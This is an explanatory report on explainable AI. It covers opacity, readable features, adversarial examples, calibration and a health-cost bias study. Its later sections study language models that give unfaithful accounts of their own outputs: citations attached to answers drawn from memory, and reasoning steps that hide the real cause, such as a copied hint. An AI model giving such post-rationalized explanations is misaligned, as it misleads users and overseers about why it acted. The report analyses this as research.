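# Explaining the outputs of AI systems, and what such explanations leave unknown

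## Inputs, outputs and the process between them

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account, given to a person, of why the system produced that output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops such accounts. It exists because the people who build AI systems can record a system's inputs and outputs exactly but often cannot say how the system gets from one to the other.

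The input is what a system receives in one use, such as the entries in a form, the pixels of an image or the text of a prompt. The output is what it returns, which may be a score, a label, an action or a text. The process is the computation by which the system turns the input into the output. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), a philosophical essay on what explainable AI ought to explain, gives the example of a bank's system that takes an applicant's personal data and returns an estimate of the risk of lending to that person.

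### What a trained model is

At the centre of such a system is a model, a function that takes an input and returns an output. Suppose a bank uses this one:

score = 2 × income − debt ratio − 15 × late payments

Income is in thousands of euros a year and the debt ratio is a percentage. The bank lends to anyone who scores 25 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000, has a debt ratio of 35% and has paid late twice scores 80 − 35 − 30 = 15, so the bank refuses. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic can repeat the calculation and see that, with one fewer late payment, the applicant would have scored 30 and received the loan. The multipliers 2, −1 and −15 are the model's parameters, the fixed numbers that determine how it treats every input.

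A bank official could pick those numbers by hand, but in machine learning a computer finds them by training. It starts from arbitrary values, calculates scores for thousands of past borrowers, compares the scores with what each borrower went on to do, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. According to Zednik, developers choose the general type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not typically choose the final parameter values.

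With three parameters this hardly matters, because people can read the values afterwards. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum like the one above into a probability.

A neural network has the same parts in far greater numbers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The networks behind large language models, which take text and return text, have billions of parameters.

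A network is hard to interpret partly because of its size and partly because its inputs interact. In the three-term rule, one more late payment lowers any applicant's score by 15 points. But suppose a single unit subtracts income, in thousands of euros, from the debt ratio and replaces negative results with zero. For the applicant above (35 − 40), it yields zero, and raising the debt ratio by three points changes nothing. For someone with the same debt ratio who earns €30,000, it yields 5, and the same increase raises the result to 8. The effect of one input now depends on another, and a network compounds such dependences over many layers. Páez therefore concludes in *Axe the X in XAI*, an essay in the philosophy of science, that even someone who could see every parameter would not know how to read them in terms of the original inputs.

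### What people ask when they ask why

Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a network that takes in hundreds of details about each applicant. The network returns a risk of 0.794 for one applicant, the bank refuses the application, and the applicant asks why. That question could mean several things.

The applicant may want to know which inputs mattered to this output. An answer might be "mostly the two late payments, and to a lesser degree the debt ratio." A bank employee can look for this answer without examining the model's internals, by changing one entry at a time and running the model again. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations that only list the inputs that mattered from fuller ones that also describe how they mattered, for instance where the cutoff between approval and refusal lies.

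An auditor would ask how the model behaves in general, and might find that risk scores rise steeply from the second late payment on and that applicants born abroad get higher scores than otherwise identical applicants born in the country. The refused applicant's own case may not reveal either pattern. If she was born locally, a correct list of the inputs that counted against her may leave out place of birth and so fail to show the discrimination. Páez draws this distinction between methods that address a single prediction and methods that address the whole function. Methods of the second kind often fit a simpler model whose outputs approximate those of the original.

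An engineer who has to repair the network needs to know what computation took place. Zednik imagines that the network combines the entries into an abstract category similar to the character trait "foolhardy". It might put an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme in that category, and so count them as risky, even if a bank employee saw nothing unusual about them. An explanation for the engineer would identify the category, trace how the network forms it from the entries, and show how it affects the score. The three-term rule needs no such extra explanation because, unlike in a network, the arithmetic that shows which inputs mattered is the whole process.

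An explanation can fit an output without describing the process that produced it, because different processes can give the same result. Sheh and Monteath compare this to drawing curves through a single data point. Infinitely many explanations fit, as infinitely many curves would, but only one matches the process that actually ran. Zednik describes an experiment in which Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method works out the brackets from the inside: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another goes from left to right and flips signs as needed: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both methods give −1, so the researchers could not tell from the answer which one a network followed. Instead, they examined its internal values partway through. Just after the network has read the 3, the running result should be −1 under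 the inside-out method and 6 under the left-to-right method. The internal values fitted the left-to-right method better.

Somebody may also ask how training made the model this way. Perhaps borrowers with two late payments defaulted more often in the bank's records, or perhaps most of those records came from one town in the year its largest employer closed. Either history could produce the same parameters, but the second is a reason to retrain the model on other data. Sheh and Monteath say researchers neglect this question, and a later survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, supports this. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, about 2% dealt with tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, compared with 18% that dealt with scoring the inputs. These figures are rough, because a language model sorted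 the papers and its labels matched a human check on 88% of a small sample, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

Finally, a complete and true account of the computation does not establish whether the output is right. It leaves open whether she would have repaid and whether the bank was entitled to refuse her. Nobody can observe whether she would have repaid, even in hindsight, because the bank never made the loan. Lipton traces much of the demand for interpretability to gaps like this, where accuracy on test data leaves out something people care about, such as whether a decision is ethical or legal.

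The question an explanation should answer depends on who is asking. Zednik argues that loan applicants mainly want to know which facts about their lives counted, and have little use for knowing how a computer represents and combines those facts. On that view, a system can be made intelligible to an applicant without looking inside it, though an engineer would need to look inside to do their job.

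### Why people cannot follow a model

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose process people cannot follow. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons for the opacity of spam filters, fraud detection, search engines and credit scoring.

One reason for opacity is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. If the bank never publishes its three-term rule, the rule is opaque to the applicant even though a child could apply it, and publishing it would solve the problem. Another reason is technical illiteracy. If the bank published its code, an applicant who cannot read code would be no better off, though a friend who can read it could help her. The third reason is machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Even with every parameter of a machine-learned model, the bank's best engineer cannot follow how the entries became 0.794.

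Neither disclosure nor expertise removes this last kind of opacity. As Sheh and Monteath observe, a printout of all of a network's parameters and internal values would describe the process without error, but nobody could use it for any but the most trivial problem. Páez claims that nobody can verify which parameter values produced an output, partly because many different settings give nearly equal accuracy. That seems too strong for a bank that runs its own model. Training could have produced many different sets of values, but the bank has the set it did produce stored on its computers. Developers typically have access to these values, as Zednik notes, but they lack a description at a level where the values mean something.

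Opacity is therefore relative to a person. Zednik takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all the elements relevant to explaining it at that time. The same loan system can be clear enough to the clerk who types in the entries but opaque to the engineer who must correct its errors, because the engineer needs to know more.

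### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

Researchers respond to opacity in two broad ways, and they usually follow Lipton in distinguishing them. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, whether or not they can explain its mechanism.

A model can be transparent to different degrees and at different levels. In the strictest sense, it is transparent if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters in a reasonable time, as with the three-term rule. A weaker standard requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Another standard applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution for some simple models, but they cannot prove this for deep networks.

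A simple type of model does not guarantee any of these. A person cannot follow a weighted sum with thousands of terms, and Lipton argues that it can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Individual parameters can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader can see the parameter in both cases, but would be wrong in at least one of them to take it as the effect of the vaccine.

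Post-hoc methods include explanations in words, pictures of the regions of an image that influenced an output, and comparisons with similar cases. Their advantage is that developers can apply them to an opaque model without reducing its accuracy. Lipton adds that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since the processes by which they make decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them. People naturally accept such explanations, but they also know that a hiring committee can cite "leadership" to hide discrimination. A post-hoc explanation may likewise convince readers without being faithful, that is, without correctly describing what made the model produce its output.

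The boundary between transparency and post-hoc explanation is blurred, as Lipton acknowledges. Some researchers analyze a trained network to find its mechanism, so they work after training but aim for transparency. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify this work as post-hoc. They distinguish all methods applied to a finished opaque model from models designed to be readable by people.

### Two words with unsettled meanings

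Lipton wrote in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors still distinguish it from "explainability" while others treat the two as synonyms. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, sets out the difference but states that it will use the words interchangeably.

Practitioners also disagree about whether "explainability" and "interpretability" differ. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in companies and universities who work on explaining language systems. Seven considered the terms interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to explaining a model's output, regardless of its inner workings, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself. With only 15 interviewees, at least two of those who called the terms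 interchangeable must also have tied explainability to outputs. The sample is small, but it suggests a working convention.

In this report, "explainability" means that people can get an account of why a system produced an output, and "interpretability" means that they can follow the process itself. A system can be explainable without being interpretable. For example, a bank may be able to tell an applicant which entries counted against her without knowing how its network processed them.

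This is the usual situation for today's large networks. Moshkovitz and colleagues, many of whom have spent years developing explanation methods, write that the field lacks a fundamental understanding of why AI models produce the outputs they do. Sheh and Monteath do not think this always matters. They suggest that a service robot that takes a surprising route can give its user any plausible reason that fits its behaviour, whereas investigators of a self-driving car's failure need the actual reason. Most uses of AI, including the refused loan, are harder to classify. For which purposes is it enough to know which inputs mattered to an output, without knowing what computation produced it?

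## Readable inputs and readable outputs

An explanation that lists a model's inputs can be no clearer than the inputs themselves. Someone refused credit by a bank can understand "two late payments counted against you" because she knows what a late payment is. If the bank told her that "x12 = 1.4" counted against her, the statement could be just as true, but she could do nothing with it.

### The units of an explanation

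*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) concludes from work in five fields that models are "only as interpretable as their features". A feature here is a quantity that a model takes in, usually a column in a table. In one project, the researchers worked with screeners who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The screeners had a risk score from 1 to 20, which came from a weighted sum much like the bank's rule but with over 400 features, all chosen by hand and named in ordinary English. The researchers added a breakdown of how much each feature contributed, but most of the screeners' confusion and distrust still came from the features. Some had awkward wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others made no sense as evidence. One expert saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had significantly lowered a risk score,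 and could not imagine how that protected a child.

Zytek and colleagues split "interpretable" into several properties. A feature is readable if its name uses words or codes that the user knows, such as "Mother is missing date of birth" rather than "M_miss_DOB". It is understandable if it refers to a real quantity that the user can reason about, such as age, but the logarithm of humidity may not qualify. It is meaningful if the user has reason to believe that it bears on the model's prediction, which is not the case for the missing date of birth. It is trackable if the user can trace it back to the raw data.

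A column named "monthly income" does well on all of these, as long as the numbers in it are real. Developers often fill gaps in a table with an average or an estimate, and satellite engineers who worked with Zytek's team were confused when a display did not mark which readings had been filled in.

Derived columns are harder to read than original ones. Before training, developers commonly rescale a column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean monthly income is €3,000 and the standard deviation is €800, an income of €3,400 becomes 0.5. That number is unreadable as an income, but the bank can convert it back exactly before explaining anything. An average can't be reversed, because a mean heart rate of 80 fits both a steady pulse and one that swings between 50 and 110. Clinicians who tested a model of complications after heart surgery found some of these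 summary features harder to interpret than the original signal, so Zytek and colleagues recommend showing the signal alongside them. This helps the doctor, but if the model received only the mean, the doctor may notice a swing in the curve and wrongly conclude that it affected the model's output.

A single pixel has a definite value but almost no meaning on its own. If a photographer shifts the camera slightly, the same dog produces different values at nearly every position. Explanations of image classifiers therefore usually show scores as a coloured overlay, and LIME, a widely used scoring method, first groups neighbouring pixels into patches. In both cases, the person looking at the picture has to recognise that a region shows, for example, an ear.

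Language models take in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Unaffordable" might arrive as "un", "afford" and "able", and a score for "un" alone is hard to interpret because the fragment reverses the meaning of what follows. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and its layers turn this into further vectors that also reflect the surrounding text. Nobody chose a meaning for each number, and a single number may not mean anything by itself. To describe these vectors in human terms, researchers need a vocabulary of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found no suitable vocabulary at the scale of modern training data, so they built one with over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents.

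### Patterns people cannot see

Even a vocabulary of that size covers only what people have words for. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that image classifiers also rely on patterns that nobody can see, let alone name. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people notice no difference, although the classifier's output changes. Ilyas and colleagues propose that the alterations work because they change something that does help to tell the classes apart, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as aberrations.

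"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. In a task that separates dogs (y = +1) from cats (y = −1), a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so f tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary changes every image, within a small permitted limit, in whichever way lowers y × f(x) most. Snout length would be robustly useful if it averaged 0.6 and the adversary could lower that only to 0.5. A faint texture that averaged 0.8 but fell to −1.2 under the same attack would be useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training only maximizes accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not favour the snout over the texture.

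Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether real photographs contain such textures. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a class they had chosen, then labelled it with that class. For example, a picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this apparently mislabelled collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

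A network trained on imperceptibly altered photographs, each relabelled with a random class, got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original collection and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class was always replaced with the same other class, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. The network still got 43.7% right, whereas one that had learned the visible shapes from this collection would have called ordinary dogs cats and got nearly everything wrong. Only the imperceptible alterations could have taught it the correct classes, so they must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs.

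The result has held up, but researchers dispute its meaning. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, researchers who were initially sceptical later replicated and extended it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should help under more than one way of training a network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes. Their narrower finding, that a network can classify ordinary photographs correctly using patterns invisible to people, is the one that matters for explanation.

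A coloured overlay that marks a dog's snout as important could mean that the model used the snout's shape or a faint texture in the same pixels. A viewer will think of the shape. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that force an explanation to look sensible can hide features the model uses. They conclude that, as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, and that the problem has to be fixed during training. That may be too pessimistic. Physicists describe ultraviolet light without seeing it, and researchers might likewise describe an invisible pattern by measuring where it occurs and what happens when they remove it. Such a description would help an engineer more than someone who wants to know why the software mistook her dog for a cat.

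### What a score of 0.7 means

Outputs look easier to read than inputs. "Refuse" is an ordinary word, but a default risk of 0.7 is a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all cases with a given score, the fraction that turn out positive equals the score. Of 100 borrowers who score 0.7, about 70 should default. If only 40 do, a reader who interprets 0.7 as a 70% risk overestimates it by 30 percentage points. If the model still ranks borrowers correctly, this error wouldn't affect a bank that lends to the 1,000 safest applicants, but a bank that sets interest rates by the score would overcharge.

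A model can be well calibrated even if no borrower with a score of 0.7 has a 70% risk of default. Of 100 borrowers with that score, 50 might have a 90% chance of default and 50 a 50% chance. On average, 45 of the first group and 25 of the second would default, for a total of 70.

One case cannot reveal poor calibration either, since a borrower who scores 0.7 and repays is no evidence of a fault. Simple alerts have the same problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 of every 100 alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they are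 poorly placed to notice such error rates, and a correct list of the vital signs behind each alert would not have revealed them.

Calibration can also fail for one group in particular, and the cause may be an input that looks readable. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines risk scores that use a patient's family history of disease. Family history is underreported in health data, more so for some racial groups than for others, so "no family history" is better evidence for some patients than for others. A model without race as an input underestimated the risk of Black participants. Adding race improved calibration and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

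### A score for cost, read as a score for need

A model can be well calibrated for something other than what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial product that US health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the academic hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

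The researchers had records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity its makers had trained it to predict. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health and spending the following year.

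At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet their costs were about the same. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

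Both findings follow from the makers' decision to train the algorithm to predict total medical spending, which it did about equally well for both groups. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care that come with poverty, lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients as reasons for the difference in costs.

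To estimate the effect on admissions to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to achieve such a large increase, because the simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target, and compared the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

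| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Healthcare Finance News carried a statement calling the researchers' conclusions misleading, on the grounds that the cost model was only one of many factors in selecting patients, the most important being the doctor's own knowledge of them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors corrected the disparity only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

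The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

If the hospital had attached an explanation to every score, one patient's might have listed two hospital stays, an expensive medication and high spending last year. Each item could be correct, because each raised the predicted cost, but a doctor who took the score for medical need would still have misread it. An alert reader might have wondered why past spending counted for so much. But no single list could show the racial disparity, just as none could show the bank's bias against applicants born abroad. The disparity appears only when someone compares many scores with health records. *AI and the Reproduction of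 Health Inequity* argues that making this comparison for each group would have exposed the problem before deployment. The scores have to be compared with need because, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* observes, a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured target.

### Text as an output

Generated text seems to need no such decoding. If the bank's chat assistant writes, "We declined your application because your debt ratio is too high," the applicant understands every word.

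Most language models produce a sentence such as "your debt ratio is too high" one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Madsen and colleagues explain that basic training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the training text. A high probability for "high" after "your debt ratio is too" is therefore, to begin with, an estimate of how such sentences continue, not an assessment of the applicant's finances. Developers usually add further training that rewards answers which people or automatic checks rate well, but a good rating is also a proxy for what the applicant wants, a true account of the bank's decision.

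The model could have produced the sentence in several ways. The prompt may have contained her file, and the debt ratio in it may have determined the wording. The model may have written a reason that is common in letters about refused loans. Or she may have mentioned her debts earlier in the chat. The wording could be identical in all these cases. A citation to her file would let her check the claim, but it would not show that the file influenced it. If her debt ratio was the bank's reason, the sentence is true however the model produced it.

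## Faithful, plausible and justifying explanations

If a bank's model refuses a loan applicant, the bank might tell her, "Your debt ratio is too high." This explanation is plausible if it convinces her, faithful if it correctly describes what made the model refuse her, and justifying if it gives a good reason to refuse her, whether or not the model used that reason. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others.

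Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece on language-processing software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made.

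Suppose the output of the bank's network depends mainly on the applicant's postcode. The explanation "Your debt ratio is too high" is then plausible, and it justifies the refusal if people with such debts often default, but it is unfaithful. "You live in the wrong postcode" is faithful but doesn't justify the refusal, and the applicant may not believe it, since she expects a bank to look at her finances. With the three-term rule, the bank could tell her that two late payments took 30 points off her score, and that explanation could be faithful, plausible and justifying.

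Plausible explanations are easy to produce. Developers can train a separate text generator on explanations that people have written and attach it to a model. The generator learns how people explain decisions like the model's, so its text may not describe how the model made them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a text next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes the text for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in that setting.

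The judge could not detect the problem by reading more carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Comparing the text with an expert's explanation would not help either, because the expert describes how the model should have decided.

Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful either. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this as a separate quality, utility. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the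 answers. A real system would need some way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but even a weak correlation between the kind of highlight and the correctness of the answer would improve users' results.

### What people expect of an explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), and they often leave the foil unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if she might have left it closed, but a poor one if she might have turned on the air conditioning instead, because the heat would explain both.

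The foil can change the correct answer even when the decision stays the same. Under the three-term rule, the applicant scores 15 and needs 25. If she asks why the bank refused her this year after lending to her last year, the answer is the new late payment, because last year she had only one and scored 30. If she asks why her brother got a loan with the same debt ratio and number of late payments, the answer is that he earns €10,000 more and scored 35. Both answers are faithful, but neither answers the other question.

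Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the full cause of an event, and pick one or two causes from many. They prefer causes to statistics, so "most applicants like you default" will not satisfy the applicant unless the bank can say why those applicants default. Miller also describes explanation as social, because people fit it to what they believe the listener already knows. A loan officer would skip the definition of a debt ratio when talking to an accountant.

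A complete explanation of a network with hundreds of inputs would have to cover the effect of every input and how the inputs interact, and Miller thinks complete explanations are too mentally demanding for people. Somebody therefore has to choose what to leave out. If the bank tells the applicant about her late payments but not that her place of birth also counted against her, everything it tells her may be true, and she will still misunderstand why it refused her.

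The person giving an explanation may also have different goals from the person receiving it. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. This principle is risky because a bank could use it to defend whichever explanation produces the fewest complaints.

A shortened explanation can still be faithful to a degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation approximates the model's process and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs where the explanation doesn't match the process. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others. They leave it to future research to determine how much faithfulness is enough.

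In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez goes further and proposes that the field should aim for understanding rather than explanation. A scientific explanation has to be true, he argues, but scientists also gain understanding from idealized models that are literally false. Will Fleisher has also defended idealized explanations of AI. Such explanations work if they are wrong only about things that don't matter for the purpose, but the applicant cannot check whether her place of birth is one of those things.

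### The orange shirt

In a 2022 panel discussion, Boris Babic of the University of Toronto criticized methods that fit a simple model to an opaque model's outputs after the fact, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. He gave the example of a judge who refuses a prisoner parole and a court clerk who explains the decision by saying that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Babic objected that the rationale these methods produce is not unique, because others would fit as well, and that it can change when new data arrive.

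The flaw in the clerk's explanation depends on facts that the example doesn't give. Suppose the prison dresses high-risk inmates in orange, and the judge goes by their files. A clerk who knew only the shirt colours could predict most of the rulings until the prison changed its uniforms, but the clerk's explanation would be unfaithful because the colours didn't influence the judge.

Suppose the judge really does dislike orange. The explanation is then faithful, and its absurdity makes it useful to the prisoner's lawyer in an appeal. If the clerk had said instead that the prisoner broke the terms of an earlier release, the explanation would have been plausible and might have justified the refusal. Nobody would have looked further, even if the judge had never opened the file.

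Whether an explanation sounds sensible therefore doesn't settle whether it is faithful. Checking would require repeating the hearing with the prisoner in a blue shirt, which is impractical because the judge would remember the first hearing. But anyone with access to a model can run it again with one input changed. LIME, the scoring method that groups pixels into patches, does this many times. This provides better evidence than the clerk has, although there may still be several ways to summarise the results.

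Babic and his fellow panellist, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, agreed that people place too much value on explanations of mechanism. Patients take prescription drugs without knowing how they work in the body, because they trust the regulators who oversee them. Such oversight is a justification for relying on a system, and it may be all a patient wants. It would help the prisoner less, because he cannot learn from a good record over thousands of cases why the judge refused him or whether the refusal was right.

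### Correct citations of unused sources

Language models can cite sources for what they write. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites these passages. Readers naturally take a citation as an explanation of where a statement came from.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved passages contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The model might take the answer from the passage, or it might produce the answer from its training and then cite the passage because it agrees. Wallat and colleagues call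 the second case post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to tell these cases apart by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one wherever it appeared in the passages, then asking the question again. A model that gave the false date had used the passages, while one that gave the original date had relied on memory. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four largest attached citations to 89–100% of those claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages.

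These percentages depend on how the researchers edited the passages. For one model with seven billion parameters, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model seems more likely to answer from memory when the date is wildly wrong. In about a quarter of cases, one larger model's answer included the date from the passage, the date it had learned in training, and a warning that the source looked wrong. The test therefore partly measures how models respond to passages that look wrong, which may differ from how they respond to ordinary ones.

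Abbas and colleagues also tried a common automatic check, using a second model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the first model's memory. They consider this unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about unedited passages, where a citation can be correct even if the claim came from memory. But the edited passages in the experiment contradicted the remembered answers, and the checker did not detect this, so the result also suggests that the checker was weak.

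In a different test, Wallat and colleagues copied a short phrase from a model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another passage and ran the model again to see whether it would now cite that passage. They used Command R+, a large model trained to ground its answers in sources. When the original statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

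The 55% is hard to interpret because a passage that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer will appear among the citations even if nobody alters it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, where they repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control without the copied words. For relevant but uncited passages, which avoid this problem, the citation moved to the altered passage for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the question set.

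In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. It evidently chose its citation by matching words rather than by finding evidence. But this result does not show that the answer came from memory, because the article about Ledger was still in the prompt and could have supplied the name.

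Someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a correct citation but not necessarily a faithful one, because the passage justifies the answer wherever the answer came from. Faithfulness matters when the documents change. Suppose the bank's assistant tells customers that the maximum debt ratio is 40% and cites the bank's lending policy, but it got the number from memory because 40% is a common limit. If the bank lowers its limit to 35% and updates the policy, the assistant may keep answering 40%.

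### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a faithful explanation. The conditions were written for chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its answer, but they apply to any explanation that gives reasons in steps. One of the paper's examples is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The long side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

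*Causal relevance* means that each stated step makes a difference to the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant. *Causal dependence* means that the answer results from the stated steps rather than from something else. Suppose a prompt includes the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". If the model writes out the usual steps but copies the 32 from the hint without mentioning it, those steps were not the real reason for its answer.

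*Completeness* means the explanation includes every cause that was critical to the answer, though not every calculation in the network. *Soundness* means the reasoning is correct by the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

Causal relevance is hard to test when either of two reasons would be enough for the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has two late payments or a debt ratio above 60%, and an applicant has both. The bank would still refuse her if only one of these were different, so changing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Researchers therefore also have to change them together.

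Soundness is a requirement for justifications, but it does not belong among the four conditions that Barez and colleagues call jointly necessary. They also say that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly. Suppose a model actually adds 5, 12 and 13, makes a mistake and returns 31. The faithful explanation is "5 + 12 + 13 = 31", which is unsound. Any sound explanation would arrive at 30, so it could not account for the output. An engineer who wants to fix the error needs the unsound explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that researchers should be able to explain a model's wrong outputs just as well as its right ones.

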